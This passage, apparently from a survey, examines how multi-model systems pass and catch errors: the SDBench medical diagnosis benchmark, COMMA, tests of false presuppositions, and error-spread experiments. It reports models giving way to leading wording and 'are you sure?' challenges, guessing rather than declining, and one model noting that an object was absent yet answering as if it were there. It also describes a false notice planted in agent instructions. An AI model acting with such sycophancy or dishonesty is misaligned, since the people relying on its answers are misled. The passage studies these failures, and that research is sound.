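Asking for one thing at a time also saved money. On the 56 recent cases, MAI-DxO scored 83.9% whether it sent its requests one at a time or in batches, but each case cost $3,991 with single requests and $5,084 with batches. A result can make the next test unnecessary. The main results used batches for realism, since a patient would rather give blood once than return for each test. The physicians made their requests one at a time, which probably lowered their costs.

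### Invented findings

In early trials, coordinators often requested details that the published case didn't contain. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but this was a clue that the real doctors hadn't pursued the same line of inquiry, and it discouraged reasonable alternatives to their approach. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic finding that fitted the rest of the case, without telling the coordinator that it was invented.

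The team's published transcript labels the gatekeeper's invented findings, which appear in 12 of its 21 answers. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. MAI-DxO first proposed IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered a blood test for it. The result was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissues, to the top of its list. It then ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test. All three results supported that diagnosis, which was correct. The genetic result came from the published case, but the gatekeeper had invented the results of the blood test, biopsy and X-rays.

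The gatekeeper's file includes the diagnosis, so any findings it invents are likely to agree with that diagnosis. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a real X-ray can be hard to interpret. A coordinator that already suspects the right diagnosis may therefore get clearer evidence in SDBench than it would in a hospital. In this case, the genetic result might have been enough by itself to make the diagnosis.

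A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some giving real findings and some invented ones, for leaked clues, unrequested results and interpretations. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. If the sample was representative, the true rate of leaks is probably below 0.6% of replies. At 14 replies per case, a rate of 0.6% could still mean a leak in about 8% of cases. An invented biopsy result can also pass this review while being clearer than a real one.

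The transcript also shows a loophole in the cost measure. The gatekeeper is supposed to withhold scans until the coordinator orders them. But when MAI-DxO asked the woman whether she had had any scans in recent months, the gatekeeper gave detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI, and the question was part of a $300 visit. A real doctor can read old scans too, so this isn't cheating, but a coordinator that asks for old results can appear to spend much less than one that orders new scans.

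The judge seems more reliable. Physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people, and disagreed with the judge on five. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. In four of the five disagreements, the judge had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the high scores.

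Memorisation of the published cases during training is unlikely to explain the results either. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 most recent cases as on the rest. The team had kept those 56 out of development, and most of them appeared after the models' training data ended.

### The limits on the physicians

The physicians' score of 20% is a poor measure of what doctors can do. Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and in practice they might refer such patients to specialists. The team barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources because the published cases are online. It also asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

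Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the study denied physicians the textbooks, colleagues and other resources of modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The restrictions are probably the more serious problem. The best of the 21 physicians scored 41%, so a larger group of generalists under the same rules would probably still have scored far below o3, but specialists with reference books might have come closer.

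The benchmark also can't measure how often a coordinator would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one, because no patient in these 304 cases is healthy or has a harmless condition.

### The 2026 study in *Science*

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a new version of the study, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October. The new version partly answers the objections about reference materials and unusual cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The study still compared MAI-DxO with individual doctors, not with teams of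 specialists.

Most of MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over physicians with references comes from the underlying model. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, at about $8,400 per case, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026). MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case.

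The dollar figures that Сизов describes as the cost of running the AI are almost certainly the prices of tests and visits, as they were in the 2025 study. Running the model in that study cost about 15 cents per case.

However, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 72% on the difficult cases by itself, less than the older GPT-5. MAI-DxO raised this to nearly 87% at a slightly lower cost, so ordering too few tests doesn't fully explain the lower score of GPT-5.5 alone. It may have ordered the wrong tests or drawn the wrong conclusions from them. The journal had published all 304 cases before GPT-5.5 came out, so any of them could have been in its training data, though a score of 72% doesn't suggest that it remembered many.

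MAI-DxO made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. The panel's structured questioning seems to help on rare and confusing cases but adds almost nothing on ordinary ones, where a good model already asks the right questions.

### Two models that each lack something

In SDBench, the gatekeeper has the whole case and never needs to ask anything. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) divides the information between two models so that each needs the other. It adapts a computer game, Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes, in which one player sees a bomb and another has the manual for defusing it. In COMMA, the solver sees a puzzle and can press its buttons, while the expert has the instructions but can't see the puzzle. The solver is the coordinator in that it asks for help and acts on it, but the expert often has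 to ask questions too.

In the wire puzzle, the solver must cut one of three to six coloured wires. The correct wire depends on the number of wires and the order of their colours, so the solver has to report both before the expert can find the rule that applies. In the keypad puzzle, the solver describes four symbols, and the expert looks for the one column of its manual that contains all four. Two other puzzles require the solver to get help without revealing private information, such as a bank PIN or medical details.

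Each of the ten puzzles has 100 versions, which makes 1,000 conversations. The limits are ten turns and three mistakes per conversation, and the main score gives partial credit for progress on puzzles with several steps. A second score charges for length. It starts from a measure of conciseness,

conciseness = 1 / (1 + τ/1000)

where τ is the average number of tokens per puzzle. A pair that uses 1,000 tokens gets 0.5, and one that uses 3,000 gets 0.25. The efficiency score is the harmonic mean of conciseness and the success score, so a pair needs both to be high.

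The table shows partial success on seven of the puzzles. In the second column, a person played the solver and GPT-4o played the expert. The other columns show two reasoning models that accept images, o4-mini and the smaller, open R1-OneVision.

| Puzzle | Person with GPT-4o | o4-mini | R1-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the right wire | 100% | 99% | 45% |
| Diagnose a skin disease without revealing private details | 65% | 58% | 24% |
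| Read out labels and press the right button | 90% | 73% | 17% |
| Do arithmetic with letters and coloured lights | 30% | 64% | 19% |
| Follow rules that depend on earlier presses | 50% | 5% | 31% |
| Match four symbols to a column in the manual | 60% | 31% | 19% |
| Find the password on a list | 80% | 60% | 0% |

If the puzzles have three, four, five or six wires equally often, and the third mistake ends the game, a solver that cut wires at random would succeed about 55% of the time. R1-OneVision's 45% on the wires is therefore not a sign of partly successful communication. Ossowski and colleagues found that many models of this type struggled to beat a player that chose its actions at random.

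The scores for o4-mini suggest where communication fails. It almost always succeeded with a list of wire colours, which is easy to put into words. It did much worse when it had to describe symbols, which may have no obvious names. Its worst result was on the puzzle where each rule depends on earlier presses and a wrong press resets the solver's progress. The two models need an accurate shared record of what has happened. The conversation history provides this, but they still have to use it correctly.

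The human score of 69% over all ten puzzles is a weak upper bound, although Ossowski and colleagues call it an idealised one. The players were the researchers, who knew the puzzles, and they played only 100 games, about ten of each kind. GPT-4o was still the expert, so it may have caused some of the failures. On the puzzle with letters and lights, o4-mini scored more than twice as high as a person paired with GPT-4o. Two people playing together would have been a better standard. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not evidence of what current models can do.

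### What a simulated answerer leaves out

Nori and colleagues describe their gatekeeper as an oracle. Its reliability makes coordinators easier to compare, because they all question the same well-informed source and their scores differ mainly because of what they ask and how they reason. But SDBench almost eliminates errors by the specialist, which accounted for many of the errors in the experiments with images.

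The gatekeeper also does some of the coordinator's work by answering in medical terms. In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO asked the woman to describe her main problems in her own words. The answer included "orthopnea requiring three pillows" and "postprandial nausea". A real patient might say that she slept propped up and felt sick after meals, or might forget to mention one of these symptoms. The coordinator would then have to recognise the symptom from her description or ask again. SDBench tests whether a coordinator asks for the right fact, but hardly tests whether it can handle an answer that is incomplete or in everyday language.

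Misunderstandings are also rarer in these tests than in real use. The gatekeeper refuses vague requests, which prompts the coordinator to be more specific. An image model will usually answer some interpretation of a vague question, and the coordinator may not detect that the interpretation was wrong.

The most misleading difference between the gatekeeper and a real specialist is in how they bluff. Both make up answers, but the gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis and makes its answers fit it. When BLIP-2 guesses the age of someone whose face is out of the picture, nothing keeps the guess close to the truth. Made-up answers in SDBench therefore tend to help the coordinator, while those from a real specialist tend to mislead it.

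A coordinator designed for a perfect answerer may also check too few of the answers it gets from an unreliable one. The physicians in SDBench made about 14 requests per case. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 77% of cases would contain at least one error, and a good coordinator would sometimes ask about the same fact in a different way. SDBench charges for a second test, and MAI-DxO is instructed not to repeat tests. COMMA's efficiency score also penalises a solver that double-checks a description. A developer who chose a coordinator by these scores might pick one that rarely checks the answers it receives.

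COMMA's expert is an ordinary model that can misread its manual or misunderstand the solver, so COMMA's scores include the effects of these errors. But researchers can't tell from a low score alone which model failed. They could get the advantages of both designs by having SDBench's gatekeeper give wrong answers at a known rate, some obviously odd and some plausible. They could then measure how much each coordinator's accuracy fell and how often it asked a question that exposed an error.

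Real patients would be a stronger test, because their answers would be incomplete and sometimes wrong, and no gatekeeper would have the diagnosis in advance. Microsoft plans such a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

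## Experiments that trace errors through questions and answers

SDBench's gatekeeper rarely misleads the coordinator, so the test can't show how a wrong answer enters a conversation or what happens to it afterwards. Other researchers study this by introducing errors deliberately. Some put a false assumption in the question, and others put a false statement in one model's input and track it through later messages.

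### Questions that assume something false

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how image models answer questions about objects that aren't there. For each of 258 photographs, the team chose an object in the picture, such as a newspaper, and a similar-looking object that was absent, such as a magazine. They asked four questions about each photograph. The table shows average accuracy for ten models, five of which the team ran both with and without written reasoning.

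| Question | All 15 versions | Five models without reasoning | The same five with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? (no television, nothing like one) | 72.8% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | 43.5% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

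A correct reply to the last two questions had to reject the assumption that the object was there. Most models correctly answered that there was no magazine when asked directly. Scores fell another 34 points when the question asked where the magazine was.

Reasoning slightly improved the answers to the direct question about the magazine but lowered accuracy on the loaded question by 21 points. Poor image recognition was therefore not the main problem. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked which side of a street sign a licence plate was on. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no plate, decided that it had to answer anyway, and answered that the plate was to the right of the sign. Many of the questions probably encouraged such answers by offering only two options, neither of which was that the object was missing.

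A false presupposition can reach the final answer in a few messages. Suppose a user asks a text-only coordinator what the person in a photograph is reading. The person has a folded newspaper, as in one of the team's photographs. The coordinator asks what the person is doing, and the specialist replies that they are sitting on a bench and reading. The coordinator guesses that someone reading on a bench has a magazine, and asks whether the magazine is open or folded. The specialist sees the folded newspaper and replies, "The magazine is folded." The coordinator then tells the user that the person is reading a magazine.

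The word "magazine" came from the coordinator, which had no access to the photograph. Once the specialist, the only model that had examined the picture, repeated the word, nothing in the transcript distinguished the coordinator's guess from an observation. Asking "What is the person holding?" would have avoided this. Qwen3.5-Plus at first described the object in the team's photograph as "a newspaper or a large magazine", so a neutral question might have brought that uncertainty into the transcript.

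### Leading wording and repeated challenges

Text models also agree more when a question presupposes its answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each worded in five ways. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. The table shows how often three models, all using reasoning, disagreed with false claims. The last column shows how often one of them agreed with true claims.

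| Wording of the request | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 78.8% | 79.2% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Mentions the claim as something the user has heard | 68.7% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Calls the claim widely accepted and asks for evidence | 63.4% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Asks for an article confirming the claim | 50.2% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 88.9% |
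| Demands a report confirming the claim | 29.6% | 63.3% | 58.8% | 91.4% |

Stronger wording mostly made Gemini 2.5 Pro agree with claims more often, which raised its accuracy on true claims and lowered it on false ones. The model's agreement therefore became weaker evidence that a claim was true. A coordinator creates the same problem if it sends a specialist the instruction "find evidence that the clock shows ten past ten."

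Reasoning helped here, though it hurt in the image tests. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 45.3% of false claims under the strongest wording. A model reasoning about the Sphinx may recall a fact that contradicts the claim, while a model looking for a magazine may find something that resembles one. But reasoning didn't always lead to a frank answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models supported false claims, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. A coordinator that receives only the final reply would not see these doubts.

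Models can differ greatly in how often they reject false presuppositions. In Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß's *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of them, while a Llama model accepted 50% and a Mistral model accepted 92%. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on a similar task with videos. People rejected 89.6% of the false claims in one set and 94.5% in another, far more than any model did, even though the prompts stated the claims with authority.

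Small changes in phrasing can affect how often a model agrees with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. In one set of wordings, the models agreed 48% of the time when the question was neutral, 41% when the sentence ended in "right?" and 68% when it ended in "maybe?", so a coordinator can't make a leading question safe just by sounding unsure. Newer models tended to resist "right?" more. When the user said they had settled on Luna before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The test measured agreement, not accuracy. The models were also answering a person rather than a coordinator, but a specialist usually receives messages from both in the same form.

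Challenging an answer also risks making the specialist abandon a correct one. Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks (cited in Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*). Suppose a specialist is right 80% of the time on questions with two options. If it changed both right and wrong answers at that 46% rate, one challenge would reduce its accuracy to 52%.

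Gupta and colleagues compared the challenge "I think you are wrong are you sure?" with the same message preceded by "I think the answer is" and a specific option. In five comparisons with small open models, naming an option made the models adopt it 14 to 49 percentage points more often. Some of these changes corrected errors, because the user named the right answer when the model had been wrong. But a coordinator without the photograph lacks the information to choose the right answer.

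The placement of a format instruction also affected how often models gave way. When the team moved the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the challenge and into the original question, one model gave way 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. A challenge that works well with one specialist model may therefore work badly with the model that replaces it.

### Specialists that guess

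A neutral question can still get a wrong answer if the specialist guesses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with factual questions that models may decline to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

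These rates cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so they differ from the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 30 and declines the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers, which is one in five of its answers. At a rate of 4%, the second gives about one wrong answer, less than 2% of its total. A coordinator that can't check the replies would usually be better off with the second model, even if that model could answer slightly fewer questions correctly.

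The questions test knowledge, so the rates may not predict how often a model guesses about a blurred clock. Abstention rates in *TRAPSBench* also depended on the type of test.

In ChatCaptioner, telling the specialist model to say when it didn't know an answer prevented only a minority of errors. In *Don't Lie to Your Friends* (2025), Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained models to recognise what they know. Ordinary training examples are poorly suited to this, because whether "I don't know" is a good answer or a needless refusal depends on what the particular model knows.

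The team placed models in small groups whose members could search different collections of documents, so they had to rely on one another. Training rewarded the whole group for reaching correct answers with little effort. A confident but wrong reply could mislead the group and lose it the reward, while admitting doubt let the others look elsewhere. No one had to label which questions each model could answer. The models became better at deciding when to search and when to withhold an answer, and this improvement carried over when they worked alone.

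This is closer to a questioning loop than most research on how errors spread, because each model had access to information that the others lacked. But the lesson depends on the other models responding well to expressed doubt. If the coordinator ignored hedged replies or treated them as facts, the specialist's hedging would be less useful.

### Questions that expose errors

The coordinator can also use questions to find mistakes. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen and colleagues had one language model cross-examine another about a claim the second had made. The examiner asks several questions about the claim, follows up if necessary, and then decides whether the claim is true. If a model invents a footballer's year of birth, for example, its answers about his age and the year of his debut may be inconsistent.

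The method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it flagged were false. The models tested are long out of date. In some tests the same model played both roles with different instructions, so the examiner could find errors by detecting contradictions, without having more knowledge than the model it questioned.

The *PVFH-Bench* results provide a newer test of the same idea. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-Plus accepted the false premise for 63.2% of the photographs. When asked directly whether the absent object was there, it wrongly said yes for only 21.7%. Even if it had accepted the false premise for all of those photographs too, at least 65% of its answers about the position of the missing object would conflict with its answer to a direct question such as "Is there a magazine?" The direct question would also cause few false alarms, because the model recognised the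 real object in every photograph. But the team asked each question separately, and a specialist that also receives the conversation log might stick to its earlier mistake.

The remaining errors show that cross-examination can miss a mistake that the model repeats. A model that mistakes a newspaper for a magazine will report a magazine in both answers. A specialist that has confused the hands of the station clock may say that the shorter hand is near the ten, which agrees with its first reading of ten past ten. Consistent answers are good evidence only if a mistake would probably have made them inconsistent.

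Inconsistent answers can also mislead, because a specialist that changes its answer after being asked "are you sure?" may be responding to the challenge. If right answers are as likely to change as wrong ones, a change is not evidence that the first answer was wrong. A separate factual question puts less pressure on the specialist to change its answer.

### Following a planted error

Cross-examination is used to look for errors of unknown origin. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread by planting a single false claim and recording which agents later stated it or relied on it. They didn't count agents that mentioned the claim only to reject it.

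The team described the spread with a model much like those for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. Let β be the chance that a message from an agent with the claim passes it on, and δ the chance that an agent drops it. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first part is the chance that the agent already had the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that it adopts the claim now. If β is 0.5, an agent that reads one message with the claim has a 50% chance of adopting it. With two such messages the chance is 75%, and with three it is 87.5%.

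While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius, is calculated from the network of who reads whose messages. For two models that read each other's messages, ρ is 1, so the claim spreads if a model is more likely to adopt it than to drop it. For a strictly one-way chain, ρ is 0 and the rule predicts no growth, yet the claim reached 92% of agents in the team's chain experiment. The full formula fits that result well, so the simplified rule is the less reliable of the two.

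The team tested six popular agent frameworks with a *tracer error*, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. But the team had put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models learn to follow. When they inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages, the claims rarely reached the final result, although 46.7% did in one framework on problems with strict rules. The second experiment is a better guide to what happens when a specialist makes an ordinary mistake.

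How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a supervisor exchanges messages with several workers, an error planted in the supervisor infected 100% of the system. An error planted in a worker infected 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, so the supervisors evidently stopped many worker errors. A questioning loop may have less protection, because its coordinator can't judge a description of a photograph it doesn't have, whereas a supervisor can often judge a worker's claim for itself.

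Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They count the rounds that contain the error before someone intervenes, and this count rose from 1.0 for a correction at step two to 3.9 for one at step six. The count would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly, so it measures how much material a late correction has to repair, not how often the repair fails.

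### Errors in a chain of models

Errors can also shrink as they pass between models. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three general models answer a question in turn, each receiving the question and all the earlier answers. A hallucination score from 0 to 1 measured how unsupported the claims in each answer were. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last.

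The team calls the ratio of the last score to the first, about 0.64, an amplification factor, but it isn't comparable to Banu's.

Part of the fall came from the choice of models. The averages reported for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 was always first and Llama-3-70B always third in the main runs. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3's score therefore improved by roughly 0.09 when it had earlier answers to revise. The rest of the 0.15-point fall may reflect Llama-3-70B's lower score rather than corrected errors.

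Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two measures could both fall because later models removed good claims as well as bad ones. The team also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. Of these, 35.2% were corrected versions of earlier errors, 19.4% were weaker versions of earlier errors, and 7.3% were errors that had become worse. Another 11.4% had disappeared, and 3.8% had been right until a later model made them wrong or removed them.

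### Predicting where errors spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to use each agent's behaviour to predict how an error would spread. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), needs measurements from pairs of runs with the same question and settings, where one run contains a planted error. Another language model scores how much the error changed each agent's input and output.

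For each agent v, REPA then fits two tables of numbers, A and M:

input change = Aᵥ × (changes in the messages and source material that v receives)

output change = Mᵥ × (input change)

Each change is a list of scores for different kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and invented claims, so the tables can represent one kind of error turning into another. To predict the final effect, the program starts with the change that the planted error made at its source and applies the tables in the order the agents work. In a chain with one kind of error, if one agent passes on half of a change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, the predicted final change is 40% of the original. When the error can travel by several routes, the program adds their effects.

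The team compared REPA with direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original one and ignores the agents in between. For each method, they ranked the experimental conditions by predicted effect and by measured effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. REPA averaged 0.84 across three base models, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. REPA predicted the size of the changes only slightly better, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A developer could use REPA to find the weakest arrangement, but not to calculate how often it will fail. The scores measure changes in content, which may or may not make the final answer wrong.

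Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the base model, when all the agents that read the shared input received the planted error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In the second case, the other agents still had the correct material and could outvote or correct the mistaken one. A wrong answer from the only specialist in a loop is more like an error in the shared input, because nothing else in the system has the correct information.

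Most of these experiments don't have a specialist with a hidden input, so their spread rates can't be applied directly to a questioning loop.

| Study | Models and their roles | Does one model have information the others lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cui and colleagues | An image model answers fixed questions | Yes, but there is no coordinator |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Group members search different documents and help one another | Yes |
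| Cohen and colleagues | An examiner questions a model about its claim | No hidden input, but one model questions another |
| Xie and colleagues | Chains, groups in which all agents talk, and supervisors with workers | No, although the supervisors act as coordinators |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | A chain of general models revises an answer | No |
| Yu and colleagues | One base model plays different roles in six arrangements | Usually not, although one arrangement has a hierarchy |

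### Remedies that researchers have tested

The evidence for neutral wording comes from single questions. Image models did much better when asked whether an object was present than when asked where it was, and small text models kept their answers more often when a challenge didn't name an alternative. None of these studies changed only the coordinator's wording in a full questioning loop and measured the effect on the final answers. But neutral wording takes almost no effort to adopt, so developers have little reason to wait for such a test.

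Checking each question for false presuppositions takes more work and can do harm. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93.7% of the false presuppositions in one set of factual questions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

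False presuppositions are also fairly rare. The team found them in about 13% of 100 real questions to chatbots. At that rate, accepting every presupposition would be right 87% of the time, while Gemini's check on the factual questions would be right only 79% of the time. The check would start to help when about one presupposition in five was false, if both kinds of mistake were equally serious. Answering without any check gave the best overall results in the team's own weighted comparison.

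A specialist with the hidden input can check a presupposition much more reliably than a coordinator relying on general knowledge. The image models in *PVFH-Bench* confirmed 97.4% of the objects that were present and rejected 77.8% of the look-alikes that were absent. If 13% of questions presupposed an absent look-alike, the specialist would answer a first question such as "Is there a magazine?" correctly about 95% of the time. The coordinator should therefore ask the specialist about the presupposition in a separate question instead of judging it itself.

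Abstention has the same trade-off, since a specialist that declines too often withholds good answers. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that training can help a specialist decide better when to abstain. Specialists vary widely in how often they guess, which suggests that choosing a different one can also help.

Experiments with text support requesting evidence. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each system and gave it passages from a search program. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no search, with 16% more tokens. Giving the passages to every agent used many more tokens and was not consistently better. Jamshidi and colleagues found that a single model with retrieved documents had a factual accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the three-model chain, although the chain had the lower hallucination score. An image specialist would have to provide evidence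 the coordinator could check, such as a crop of the picture if the coordinator has vision. Another sentence from the same specialist would be much weaker evidence.

None of these experiments tested a second specialist that examined the same hidden input independently. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy fell slightly when only one agent received a planted error. That result depends on the other agents having the correct material and using it. A second image model would also offer less protection if it tended to make the same errors as the first.

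Yu and colleagues tested targeted rechecking more directly. They disabled one agent's role in each system, which reduced accuracy from 32% to 17%, and then restored only one agent's instructions. When they used REPA to choose that agent, accuracy rose to 31%. In a related test, REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that picked the agent whose behaviour had changed most. The team had created these faults, which are probably easier to locate than a misread clock.

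Xie and colleagues built a program that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back for correction and passes on those that follow from confirmed ones. Depending on the setting, it marks the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base.

The table shows how often a system with planted false claims produced a usable result that didn't contain those claims. Some of the planted messages presented the claims as company policy or urgent security advice.

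| Method | Usable results without the false claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Program marks uncertain claims without checking them | 88% | 21,227 |
| Program checks uncertain claims from the most influential agents | 91% | 30,844 |
| Program checks all uncertain claims | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking everything took nearly twice the resources of checking only the most influential agents and improved the result by two points. Removing the errors made a bigger difference. When the system detected false claims but didn't block them or send them back, 3.1% of runs avoided the planted claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. A coordinator that doubts an answer should therefore replace it in the history with a corrected one, because later steps may still rely on the original if it only has a warning beside it.

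## Comparisons with a single agent

Checking the messages between models takes a lot of work, and a model working alone sends none. A fair test of a multi-model system therefore needs a *single-agent baseline*, in which one model does the whole task, ideally with the same tools and computing budget.

### The objection and the reply

The objection to using several models is that a single agent will often do as well. A message between models leaves out some of the information the sending model had, while a single agent keeps everything in one history. Several models also generate more text in total, so a higher score may come from the extra computation rather than from dividing the work.

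Tran and Kiela made the theoretical case using the data-processing inequality. They also found support for it in tests of three model families on questions that require several linked facts, with equal numbers of reasoning tokens. Results from other matched comparisons mostly agree. *PACE* pools 96 comparisons of single agents with two multi-agent designs, using equal numbers of reasoning tokens. The teams scored 0.7 points lower on average and won a third of the comparisons. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), refining a single agent raised its success rate by 9.7 points and refining a three-role team raised the team's by 11.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team only tied with the single agent despite using two to three times as much computation.

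Some ways of dividing the work do improve results. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5's score on a task with a lot of text rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert divided the work. Six systems that divided work automatically failed the same task. On almost all other tasks, they did worse than a vote among repeated answers from one model, which often cost less than a tenth as much.

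The reply to the objection is that the single agent must be able to read everything the team can, and a coordinator without the photograph can't. Let Y be the correct answer, C the coordinator's own context including its questions, X the hidden input and M the specialist's replies. Then

I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; C, M) ≤ I(Y; C, X)

The first inequality holds because replies can't hurt an ideal reader, who can ignore useless ones. The second is the data-processing inequality again. In the York example, a coordinator alone can only guess the waiting time, and the specialist's replies let it do better. The pair's improvement over the coordinator alone measures the benefit of access to the photograph. Matched-budget studies are concerned with the performance lost by getting that access through messages, which is measured by comparing the pair with a model that has the photograph.

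Unequal access can also keep useful information hidden. *Consilience* (2026) studies tasks in which each agent has a private clue that the group can use only after that agent reports it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a helper may find something relevant and never pass it on.

### Five designs on six tests

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

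- In the independent design, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised design, a coordinator assigns work to three agents and reviews their reports, for up to five rounds.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- The hybrid design has a coordinator and also lets the agents send one another some messages.

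The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, design and test, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models in the main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025. All designs had the same tools and task prompts. The table shows average scores for the single agent and three of the teams.

| Test | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
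|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web pages) | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 32% | 35% |

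Kim and colleagues report relative changes ranging from 80.8% better than a single agent on Finance Agent to 70% worse on PlanCraft. Across the first four tests, the single agent and the centralised team averaged almost the same, 46.6% and 46.3%, because the large gain and the large loss cancelled out.

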